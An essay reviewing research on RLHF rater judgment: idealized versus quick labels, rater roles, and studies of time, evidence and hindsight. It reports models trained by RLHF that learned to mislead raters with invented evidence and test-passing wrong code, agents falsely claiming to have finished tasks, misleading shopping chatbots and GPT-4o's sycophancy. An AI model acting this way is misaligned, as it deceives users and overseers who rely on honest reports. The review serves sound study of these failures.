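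Enoch considers other reasons for idealizing and rejects most of them. One is that the idealized view may give the right answers, but many possible theories would do that, so a theory needs something else in its favor. Another is that it may fit how people ordinarily argue, since they trust a preference more when the person knows what they're choosing. Enoch replies that people do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that value exists independently of their preferences. He allows one exception, for philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that many leading idealizers, including Railton and Brandt, were doing that, so the exception covers much of what Enoch criticizes.

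Sobel also offers his own reason, which he illustrates with a test of which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have the person cleanse their palate between flavors, make sure they were about equally hungry each time and vary the order. The tester doesn't need to know the person's favorite in advance and could run the test double-blind. The precautions track what each flavor tastes like, not which one is best. Sobel thinks idealized preferences work the same way. If someone wants a thing only because they have the wrong idea of it, then in a sense they want something they imagined, not the thing itself.

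He also doesn't think this imposes an alien standard on anyone. A person who asks locals where to eat isn't worried that the answer will give them desires that aren't their own. By contrast, a view that counted every actual want equally would have to include wants the person disowns.

I think Sobel's answer works for much of what developers might want to do. One difference from the ice cream case is that a rater can usually examine both outputs in full.

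It gives them a reason to have raters open the citations, run the code and read both answers to the end, but not to make raters kinder or more patient. The poetry course is harder to classify, because its teacher could say that students now hear rhythms they used to miss. Sobel would presumably count some of that as a more accurate grasp of the poem, and he also allows information to change what people want for its own sake. For example, someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it and still be better off eating it.

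### When a developer may overrule a rater

Whether a developer may replace a quick label also depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles: extension, evidence and authority.

On the extension model, raters stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge everything themselves. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT project, whose researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and screened raters partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. Designers have no reason to keep a rater's label if they disagree with it. Giving the rater another hour helps only if it brings the label closer to what the designers would say. The designers may have judged in a hurry too, so the worry about quick verdicts then applies to them instead of the raters.

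On the evidence model, a label gives designers a reason to believe something, and they would be irrational to ignore it just because they disagree. Whether other evidence can outweigh it depends on what they are trying to measure. If they want to know whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine, better evidence can outweigh the label, whether from a pharmacist or from the same rater after an hour with a reference book. But if they want to know whether a community finds some song lyrics offensive, the rater's reaction is part of what they are trying to measure. More study could even make the label worse, because a rater who has spent an afternoon reading about the history of a slur may no longer react as their neighbors do. How the community would react after the same reading is a different question.

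On the authority model, raters act like a small legislature. Their decision gives designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, even if the designers think it is wrong. Coyne doesn't believe that a lone rater has this authority. A group can have it if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the designers have agreed to be bound by its decisions. Even then, its rulings on what is harmful must at least reflect a reasonable view of harm.

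The authority model separates considered labels from idealized judgments more sharply than the other two. Legislators get briefings, time and debate before they vote, so designers can offer a panel all of these without weakening its authority. But they can't replace the panel's vote with the one they predict it would have cast after a year of thought, because the panel never cast that vote and the designers would be making the decision.

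Coyne finds that many project teams mix the roles without noticing. NVIDIA dropped the ratings that disagreed most, which is reasonable if the ratings are evidence about facts but would defeat the purpose if the raters were there to represent the public. He also warns that a company may advertise its raters' independence while keeping control, so that it seems less responsible for any harm. Appealing to what people would want on reflection carries the same risk, because it attributes a decision to people who never made it.

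He recommends splitting the rating task up and choosing a role for each part. Factual accuracy calls for evidence, and whether a chatbot should take sides on a political controversy calls for authority. He leaves tone mostly to the company, because it owns the product and has a reputation to protect. That seems right for a chatbot's house style, but less so for a poem a user asked for, where the user's taste is surely what counts.

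### Correcting beliefs and slips

The third answer to the question of conditions is to correct a label only if the rater believed something false about the output or made a slip they would admit to. For example, a rater might miss an invented sentence in a summary, or click the wrong answer.

Even the critics of purification accept some corrections of this kind. Infante and colleagues give the example of energy companies that sell the same product at different prices. When the tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. It's fair to call that a mistake, because nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same thing and anyone can check the prices. They don't think an apple and a Mars bar can be ranked this way. They also contrast the energy example with a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The parent may well be right to do so, but the child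 really does want the chocolate and would enjoy it, so the parent isn't correcting a mistake about the chocolate.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) seems to take this limited approach, but its standard for a bad decision comes close to full idealization. They want officials and companies to arrange choices so that people end up better off "as judged by themselves". But when they explain what makes a decision bad, they compare it with the one a person would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Applied to labels, the first two conditions could cover the missed sentence and the wrong click. Unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control go much further. Someone who eats the cake while wishing they wouldn't has two conflicting wants, and if we imagine them with complete self-control, we side with one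 of those wants against the other.

Critics have also objected to the way nudges work. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch prefer rational persuasion because it leaves people in control of their own decisions. This is easy to do with labels. A developer who finds that a citation is fake can tell the rater and let them decide whether to change the label. This takes more work than changing it automatically, but it shows whether the rater actually accepts the correction, which the developer would otherwise have to guess.

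Another approach uses only choices that people have already made. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose discarding choices made when something impaired a person's attention, their grasp of the information or their ability to carry out a decision. They count a preference between two options only if it holds however the options are presented, and leave other pairs unranked. A labeling project could discard ratings made from a misleading camera angle and keep only preferences that stay the same when the options are shown in a different order. This may leave many pairs unranked, but a reward model has to score every output.

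The hardest part is telling a false belief from an aim. A rater who prefers confident answers may just like the style, or may take confidence as a sign of accuracy. In the second case, showing them that the confident answer is wrong should change the label. The label looks the same either way, so the rater's written reason matters. If it depends on something false, such as "this one cites a real study", the developer has something to correct. If the rater wrote only that one poem made them laugh, there is no factual claim to check.

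Enoch would ask why this line matters. Sobel reads Enoch's challenge as applying equally to someone who corrects only beliefs about how to get what a person wants, since that also treats some wants as more important than others. The best reply is probably the evidence claim, limited to cases where the rater's aim is clear, because that aim already explains why the error matters.

Limited correction has two weaknesses. It only works once somebody has found the mistake, so it helps little with the errors that worry Irving and Askell most, which look plausible to everyone involved. It also leaves bad aims in place. If a rater marks down an answer because they dislike the group its author seems to belong to, and stands by the rating after realizing this, there is no false belief or slip to correct. A developer can still refuse to train on the label, and probably should, but it should say that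 it is acting on its own values instead of claiming to know what the rater would have wanted.

### Reflective endorsement in Claude's constitution

At least one developer has appealed to reflection in writing. Anthropic trains its AI model Claude using *Claude's Constitution*, a document about Claude's intended values and behavior. Its lead authors are Amanda Askell, who co-wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, and Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who invented Francene. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) don't want Claude to encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their interest, but they accept the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can just supply it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their skills.

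The wording is hypothetical, but the idealization is limited, since nobody has to imagine the user with unlimited time or knowledge. In the coding example, Claude relies on what the user has said. Otherwise it is supposed to go by what it can reasonably infer about the user's interests. The same passage warns Claude against assuming too much about what users "really" want and tells it to ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

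The test for deception is narrower still. Askell and colleagues define deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that a person hasn't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood what was happening. The test corrects only the person's ignorance of what Claude is doing. This is like telling a rater that a citation is fake, except that Claude usually has to predict whether the person would agree.

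Under the constitution, Claude should mostly respect a user's actual choice when the user understands the risks. If someone wants to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs. Claude should also care about users' long-term flourishing, and the guide there is what people have generally learned about being good for one another, such as that flattery and isolation do harm, rather than the user's own verdicts, actual or idealized. Claude would therefore have a reason not to flatter a user who enjoys flattery, even if the user would still want it after thinking it over.

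## Do ratings change when raters have more time and evidence?

The choice between quick and considered labels matters only if raters judge differently when they have more time and evidence. This is easiest to test on questions with checkable answers, such as what happens in a story or whether a program works. For these questions, unlike for the goldfish poems, we can check whether a changed verdict is an improvement.

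Casper and colleagues distinguish three reasons raters can get such questions wrong. Raters may lack time, attention or care, they may not see everything they need, or they may struggle even with full information and plenty of time. Casper and colleagues think developers can fix much of the first two problems by running RLHF better, but they call the third a fundamental limit of the method. An experiment that gives people better conditions often changes more than one of these problems at once.

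### Forty-five seconds or an hour

The largest gap between hurried and unhurried people comes from *QuALITY*, a reading test that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to find out whether language models could understand long texts. They hired writers, most with a degree or professional experience in literature or teaching, to write multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of very roughly 4,000 words. Online workers who had passed a qualifying reading test then answered the questions under two sets of conditions.

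In the timed version, workers could study the question and its four options for as long as they liked. The article then appeared for 40 seconds, enough to skim it or search for a word. After it disappeared, they had five seconds to answer. In the untimed version, workers read the whole article and answered all 20 questions about it, which took them 50 to 60 minutes. Workers in both versions earned a bonus for correct answers.

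Timed readers got 48.2% of the questions right and untimed readers got 91.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The timed readers were clearly trying, since they got 83.8% right on check questions designed to be answerable in 45 seconds. At least three of the five timed readers were wrong on half of the questions in the final dataset, so an occasional careless reader doesn't explain the low score.

Part of that gap comes from the design. Writers earned an extra $1.20 for each valid question that most timed readers got wrong, which encouraged them to write questions that readers couldn't answer by skimming. The untimed readers were also scored against a key they had helped to set, the majority vote of their answers and the writer's. Pang and colleagues checked this by giving 367 questions to new readers whose answers didn't count toward the key. The majority vote of three new readers matched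 the key 93.5% of the time, so the circularity probably matters little. The bonus matters more, and ordinary questions would likely show a smaller gap.

The time limit also restricted how much of the article people could read. At 250 words a minute, a reader gets through about 170 words in 40 seconds, or 4% of a 4,000-word article. An extra hour with only those 170 words would presumably have helped little. The experiment shows that people answer much better when they have time to read the evidence, but it doesn't show that they answer better when they think for longer.

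### Three minutes and a persuasive argument

Raters usually judge an answer they didn't write, and it may come with an argument in its favor. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this situation in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using the same reading questions. They cut each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. A language model picked an option and argued for it. The raters, 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, had the article and three minutes to decide which option was right.

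In a second task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could write and run their own tests. The true verdict came from a much larger set of tests, 34 per problem on average.

Wen and colleagues had raters judge outputs from before and after RLHF without telling them which was which. They trained two versions of the reading model, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from people who had judged similar arguments with no time limit, and the other from the votes of ordinary chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

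| Task and source of the reward | Raters' error rate, before → after RLHF | False-positive rate, before → after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, ratings with no time limit | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot users' votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rate is the share of all outputs that raters judged wrongly. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that they accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Raters approved outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. In the first row, raters judged more than half of the outputs wrongly after training.

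After training, the models' mistakes were harder to spot. The reading model had sometimes defended one option at first and the other by the end. Now it argued consistently for the wrong option, and raters found its invented evidence more convincing. One rater agreed with a wrong answer because of its made-up statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so the students relied more on their own tests. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five of those tests, whereas the earlier model's typically failed the first. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't putting in less effort.

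The first row is the most relevant to the choice between quick and considered labels, because its reward model learned from people who had as much time as they wanted, and the language model still learned to mislead. Unhurried ratings may still offer some protection. A reward model predicts its raters' judgments imperfectly, and the final raters had only three minutes, so nobody knows whether the original raters would have been misled by the new arguments. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, its accuracy improved and it misled raters far less often when it was wrong.

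Every rater in this experiment worked under time pressure, so the experiment can't show how many errors more time would have prevented. The models were also small, at about seven billion parameters, and are more than two years old. A stronger model might be right more often, but its errors might also be harder to detect.

### Taking the clock away

Raters can miss most of the flaws they are looking for even with no time limit. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave labelers a passage and a summary of one aspect of it, such as the story's setting, and asked them to list as many flaws in the summary as they could. The labelers could take as long as they liked, and were told to spend enough time to cover every possible criticism in at least 90% of cases.

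In some of the summaries, another labeler had deliberately included a flaw meant to be hard to detect, and had recorded what it was. Reviewers working alone found the flaw only 27% of the time.

Casper and colleagues describe this study as showing that people miss over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. That is slightly imprecise, because the 27% applies to flaws that someone planted to deceive, and people may well catch a larger share of ordinary mistakes. But planted flaws reasonably represent the errors that worry Wen and colleagues, since training a model for raters' approval favors the mistakes raters overlook.

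The labelers had unlimited time, but Saunders and colleagues also told them to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so some probably never reached the sentence that would have exposed the flaw. The study had no rushed group, so it can't be used to estimate how much worse the labelers would have done in three minutes. It does give developers a reason not to let raters decide for themselves when they have checked enough.

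A second group of labelers also saw up to eight criticisms written by an AI model. They found the planted flaw 45% of the time and took about as long as the first group. Both groups had the whole passage, so the criticisms gave the second group places to look but no new facts about the passage. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of this group's criticisms valid, against 73% for labelers working alone, so the extra criticisms the group reported weren't mostly false alarms.

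Seeing an AI's criticisms also lowered labelers' ratings. On ordinary AI-written summaries, labelers working alone found something to criticize 54% of the time and gave an average score of 5.6 out of 7. With the AI's criticisms, they found something 78% of the time and gave an average score of 4.9.

But if both summaries in a preference pair lose 0.7 points, the rater still picks the same one. Saunders and colleagues first had labelers compare answers, but found this harder to work with and switched to listing flaws. Their result therefore shows that raters miss many flaws, but not how many preference labels would change if raters caught them.

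### Sources and background knowledge

Raters may also need evidence that isn't in either output, such as the papers an answer cites. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied which answers researchers preferred when they could open the cited sources. In the larger of their two datasets, 102 researchers made 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions. The smaller has 169 comparisons by annotators who had PhDs or were working toward them.

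They measured how widely an answer spreads its citations with a standard formula for diversity:

D = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different papers give D = 2, and four citations to the same paper give D = 0. They then estimated how the chance of winning a comparison varied with each feature, allowing for other differences such as length.

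The researchers tended to prefer answers with fewer but more varied citations. When an answer's advantage in citation diversity grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning was 1.8 percentage points higher in the larger dataset and 11.7 points higher in the smaller one. The same increase in its advantage in number of citations went with a drop of 3.5 points in the larger dataset and 6.5 points in the smaller one. Some answers in the smaller dataset had citation numbers that didn't match their reference lists, and a one-standard-deviation increase in these mismatches went with a drop of 10.1 points.

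A rater can notice all of these features without opening a single paper, so they don't show that the experts used the evidence. A rater can find even the mismatches by comparing the numbers in the text with the list at the end. Hou and colleagues also stress that their results are correlations, and they warn that experts, too, can judge citations by lazy shortcuts. Every researcher had access to the sources, so there is no comparison group to show whether access changed many verdicts or almost none.

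A different kind of background information did change preferences in an experiment on self-driving cars. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) starts with the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the trained car will drive perfectly, but the inland road is better if it will sometimes swerve. A rater comparing the two drives therefore has to guess how well the car will drive after training.

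The researchers showed one group of participants a video of the car driving safely, a second group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, quickly in one clip and more cautiously in the other. After removing people who failed attention checks and evening out the groups, the researchers had 46 people in each. They used only the answers people gave with extreme confidence.

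People who had seen the crash favored cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31), so if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would favor cautious driving more about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

The two videos gave people different impressions, but neither was the better condition, and the driving clips have no correct answers to check the ratings against. To test whether accurate impressions help, Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent that crosses a grid with cliffs and sometimes makes a random move. Simulated raters labeled its paths assuming that it would move at random 0%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the time.

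Agents usually scored highest when the labels were based on an accurate assumption about how often the agent would move at random. An agent that never moved at random averaged 7.92 with labels based on the correct rate and 3.47 with labels based on a rate of 50%. An agent that moved at random half the time averaged −7.36 with labels based on the correct rate and −8.45 with labels based on a rate of zero. The exception was an agent that moved at random 10% of the time, which averaged 3.11 with labels based on a rate of zero and 1.47 with labels based on the correct rate.

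They also prove a limit on the damage in a simplified case. Suppose the rater misjudges the long-run value of one action in one situation by δ, and training follows every preference exactly. The loss in the agent's expected score is then at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that each step gives to the next step's rewards. If γ is 0.9, the loss can be up to ten times the rater's error. So a developer who knows that a system is clumsy has good reason to tell the raters, who can't learn it by looking longer at two clips.

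### Tired raters

Raters also get tired when they spend more time working carefully on each item. The untimed readers in Pang and colleagues' study had to answer 80 questions on one page, 20 about the article and 60 about the quality of those questions, before they could submit anything. A developer who asks for more care but the same number of items a day may get ratings from tired raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that a rater's condition at the time, including their mood and attention, could systematically change which outputs they prefer. Take a simple case with only two states. If a fraction t of the labels come from tired raters, the share of labels favoring output A is

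(1 − t) × P(A, rested) + t × P(A, tired)

Suppose rested raters prefer response A to response B 60% of the time, and tired raters prefer it 40% of the time. If tired raters supply 30% of the labels, A is preferred in 54% of them and the reward model learns to score it higher than B. If they supply 70%, A is preferred in only 46% and the model learns to score it lower. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make the estimate of 46% more precise.

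This is so far a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, and much less from people who rank chatbot answers. Testing the hypothesis is also difficult because available preference datasets seldom record a rater's workload, breaks or time on the task. It seems very likely that raters become somewhat less careful over a long day, but it is unknown whether this pushes them toward a particular kind of answer.

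### The price of a careful verdict

The benchmark *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much work a careful verdict can take. It required reliable verdicts on whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer or phone, such as editing a file or finding something on a website. The record of each attempt contains the agent's screenshots, reasoning and actions, and can run to 100 steps.

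1. Three annotators read the entire record independently and decide whether the agent succeeded.
2. They tag a failed run with the kinds of error that caused it. They score a successful one on how efficient it was and how well its actions matched the request.
3. If all three agree on success or failure, that verdict is final.
4. If they disagree, two senior reviewers go through the record together and decide. They discuss the case instead of counting votes, and they can throw it out.

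The work took about 800 hours for 1,019 records, or 47 minutes per record. The total includes a further check of the hardest cases and some time on records left out of the final set. At the same rate, NVIDIA's roughly 40,000 comparisons would take over 31,000 hours, around 15 years of full-time work for one person. Sun and colleagues needed about a hundred times more data to train their reward model than to test one, so they used AI judges to label the training data.

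The careful procedure was needed because some failures look like successes. Sun and colleagues built a set of 284 hard cases, mostly from records on which the three annotators had disagreed. In many of the failures, the agent says it has finished when it hasn't, and the researchers report that these runs briefly fooled even trained annotators. The agents are far more capable than the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but people misjudge their work in much the same way.

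Sending only disagreements to senior reviewers saves money, but it catches an error only if at least one annotator notices it. If all three annotators believe the same false claim, they agree, and the case never reaches a senior reviewer. A fourth annotator who reads the record the same way wouldn't help.

Labels also depend on the rules annotators are given. Under Sun and colleagues' instructions, an agent fails if it gives a correct answer without finding or checking it on the computer. An annotator who didn't know that rule could mark the agent as successful even after studying the record at length.

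### Time, evidence or expertise

None of these studies varies time, evidence and expertise separately.

| Study | Time | Evidence | Expertise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pang and colleagues | 45 seconds or no limit | A glimpse of the article or all of it | Same pool of workers |
| Wen and colleagues | Same limit for everyone on a task | Same for everyone on a task | Not compared |
| Saunders and colleagues | No limit for anyone | Same passage, with or without suggested flaws | Same pool of labelers |
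| Hou and colleagues | Not compared | Sources open to all the researchers | Researchers only |
| Dandekar and colleagues | Not compared | Safe video, crash video or none | Not compared |
| Sun and colleagues | Not compared | Full record for everyone | Senior reviewers for disputed cases only |

Only Pang and colleagues' study compares short and long time limits, but raters given more time also saw more of the article, so the study doesn't separate the effect of time from that of evidence. Saunders and colleagues' study comes closest to testing evidence alone. Showing raters suggested flaws raised detection from 27% to 45%, with the same passage and about the same amount of time.

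Raters' skill may matter a lot. In the reading test, the timed readers' accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, although they still had only 45 seconds. Pang and colleagues think the readers had found better ways to search. Practice may not explain the whole rise, because the questions changed from round to round and the researchers dropped some weak workers. But the question writers were getting feedback on how to make their questions harder, which should have lowered accuracy. Training also seems to have helped the labelers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project.

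The most plausible reading is that evidence does most of the work. Time helps when it lets a rater reach evidence they would otherwise miss, and skill helps them find it quickly. Once a rater can read everything relevant, further time helps only if they look in the right place, and Saunders and colleagues' labelers often didn't. (Sun and colleagues found something similar when they varied the conditions for AI judges: hiding the agent's written reasoning and actions cost 7.2 percentage points of accuracy on average, while extra thinking barely helped the strongest judges.)

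This suggests that a developer with a fixed budget should first show raters the passage behind each citation, the result of running the code or the agent's known weaknesses, and only then pay for longer sessions. An experiment could test this by giving some raters three minutes per item and others thirty, and highlighting the relevant passage for half of each group. If the three-minute raters with highlighting did as well as the thirty-minute raters without it, developers could get most of the benefit of longer sessions for little more than the price of short ones.

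## Do ratings change once people see what followed?

Raters can open a citation or run a program before judging an output, but they can't look up how a recipe will turn out. People often ask chatbots for advice, and its value depends largely on what happens to those who follow it. A hindsight rating is one that people give after seeing those consequences. In the notation J(x, c), the conditions c then also include what followed from acting on the output.

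No later event could show a reader that they picked the wrong goldfish poem. But a quick rating of advice about a purchase, an illness or a quarrel is partly a forecast of how the advice will turn out, and raters often base that forecast on information from the chatbot itself.

### Rating a forecast

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training chatbots with simulated hindsight, sets out the difference between the two kinds of rating. A person talks to a chatbot and then acts. Let s be the state of the world when the conversation ends, such as whether a television on sale has 8K resolution, z the person's state of mind at that point, and θ what they care about. EU(s, z; θ) is the total benefit the person can expect if the world is in state s and they make their decisions in state of mind z.

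The person doesn't know s. The foresight value is an average over what they believe about it:

V_foresight = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from the person's beliefs b(s | z)

The hindsight value is an average over a prediction that doesn't depend on what the chatbot told them:

V_hindsight = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from an independent prediction P(s)

The person's state of mind affects what they do in both formulas, but it affects what they expect to happen only in the first. A chatbot can therefore raise the foresight value just by making the person optimistic.

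Suppose a store's listing omits a television's resolution, and 30% of such televisions are 8K. A shopper values buying an 8K television at 1, buying any other at −1, and leaving without buying at 0.

| Chatbot | Shopper's belief that it's 8K | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading | 90% | Buys | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Candid | 30% | Leaves | 0 | 0 |

A reward model trained on foresight ratings will score the misleading chatbot above the candid one, and training on hindsight ratings will reverse that order. An expectation of 0.8 is right for a shopper who believes what they were told, so the misled shopper isn't being careless.

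Waiting for real consequences is slow and can hurt people, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate them. The simulation may be wrong, but the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by misdescribing the television, because the simulator isn't given the conversation. In tests with simulated customers, a small chatbot trained on immediate ratings left customers with an average benefit of −0.71, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.18 when a much larger model simulated the consequences for training, and 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model did.

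Independence removes the incentive to distort the prediction, but the prediction can still be wrong. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a supplement cures colds, hindsight ratings will reward a chatbot for recommending it.

Raters can also look too soon. Liang and colleagues show that if raters see N steps of consequences, their estimate of how much better one chatbot is than another can be off by at most

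γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

where γ is again the weight that each step gives to the next step's rewards, and R is the gap between the best and worst reward possible in one step. If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. Someone who rates a career course on graduation day may still be missing most of what matters.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people recruited online. One chatbot had learned from simulated customers' immediate ratings and the other from their hindsight ratings. Each participant got a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of three products whose features they couldn't see. They questioned one chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose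 whether to keep the product or return it.

| Average result | Chatbot that learned from immediate ratings | Chatbot that learned from hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would think the chatbots were equally good. These ratings did rise with the actual benefit among people who used the second chatbot (p = 0.0005), but they showed no significant relationship with it among people who used the first (p = 0.47). Quick ratings seem to work reasonably well until a chatbot learns to please the people who give them. Wen and colleagues' raters similarly misjudged more answers after RLHF than before.

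The researchers assigned the requirements, so no shopper could discover that 8K made no difference to their enjoyment, or that they'd rather have kept the money. The study tests whether hindsight corrects false beliefs, not whether it changes what people value. Even someone who thinks developers should correct only mistakes could accept every change the study produced.

The "outcome" was also a fact that already existed when people gave their first rating. The chatbot had access to each product's specifications, so a developer could have made the same correction by showing raters those specifications. Raters need hindsight only when the outcome can't be looked up yet, as with the recipe.

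Seeing the outcome of one choice also doesn't show how the alternatives would have turned out. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings claimed that only the $950 one did, and the customer bought it. A customer who then learns only that the racks adjust has no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tried a version of hindsight that reveals more about the alternatives, but people seldom get that information in real life.

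### Ratings two days later

There is much less evidence from people's own tasks. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people used a browser extension called BITE for two weeks. After a chatbot conversation on a topic such as travel or homework, a pop-up prompted them to rate the answer. If they later opened an email that seemed related, a second pop-up showed them the conversation and prompted them for a new rating. The extension captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, an average of 44 hours apart.

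Trust fell in 32 cases and rose in 8 (p = 0.045). Relevance fell in 36 and rose in 18, and accuracy fell in 20 and rose in 3, but neither change was statistically significant. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it was no longer in force. Another discussed a school project with a chatbot, read several papers, and then raised their ratings of its answer.

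This is very weak evidence. Only one of the five measures, trust, passed the usual 0.05 threshold, and five independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 23% of the time. The 71 conversations came from only eight people. Clarity fell 29 times and never rose, yet its p-value was 0.068. The test produces that value when only four people change, all in the same direction, so the 29 drops probably came from four participants.

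Most of the conversations (69%) were about homework, and an email related to a conversation doesn't show that anyone acted on the advice. Answering the surveys also made one participant warier of chatbots' praise in general. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell better judgment from hindsight bias, the tendency to think something was likely all along once it has happened. The study shows that a developer can collect ratings like these during ordinary use, so a larger version would be worthwhile.

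### Approval and regret

Developers have far more data from users who click thumbs up or thumbs down, usually before they have seen much of what follows. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to find conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could harm users in one of three ways. Users might form false beliefs, for example if Claude confirms that the neighbors are spying on them. They might let Claude make their moral judgments, such as whether a partner is "toxic". Or they might let it make personal decisions or write personal messages for them, such as a breakup text that they send word for word.

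Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms got a thumbs up more often than average.

Some of these conversations also contained signs that the harm had happened. Approval stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, but was well below average when they had acted or made judgments against their own values. The second result is partly circular, because the classifiers treated expressions of regret as a sign of that kind of harm. The contrast still makes sense, because someone who sends an AI-written message to an ex and gets blocked learns quickly that it was a mistake, while someone who wrongly believes the neighbors are spying may never find out. Asking for ratings a month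 later would help in the first case but might not in the second.

These are correlations among people who chose to leave feedback. Each click also covers a whole conversation, so it can't show how the user would have rated a different reply.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness would favor such replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited them, for example by asking to be told what to do, and generated 32 replies to each. They then used the reward model to select the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large samples. The share of risky replies among those selected barely changed as the samples grew, which suggests that the reward model neither favored nor penalized them much. That is better than the thumbs-up data might suggest, but it gave Claude little incentive to avoid such replies. The prompts were artificial, and the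 AI that classified the replies was inconsistent.

The paper offers another explanation for the high approval, "a robust human desire to defer". People often let doctors and accountants make decisions for them. By the paper's definition, deferring is harmful only if it leaves people with false beliefs or leads them to judge or act against their values. A quick thumbs up doesn't show whether deferring was harmful. Hindsight ratings could in some cases, because a person who really wanted to hand over a decision should still be glad they did once they know what followed. But if the decision turned out badly through chance, they may regret a sensible choice.

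### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. Test users had liked the update, but it made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to roll it back three days later. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

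OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released the update because test users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

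Test users' quick approval misled OpenAI, but hindsight ratings might not have caught the problem either. The company changed course after two days of monitoring how people used the model and what they reported, and its written principles already discouraged flattery. It doesn't report that the original test users changed their minds. The best warning came from expert testers, who hadn't seen any long-term consequences but had more experience of how the model should behave. The case therefore supports relying on expertise at least as much as on hindsight.

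### Asking users what matters to them

People may not know what drives their own choices, so a developer who asks users what matters to them, rather than waiting for outcomes, could mispredict what they will want. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary email situations and asked which email they would rather have AI help them draft. The situations differed in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the sender's importance, and whether the email was routine.

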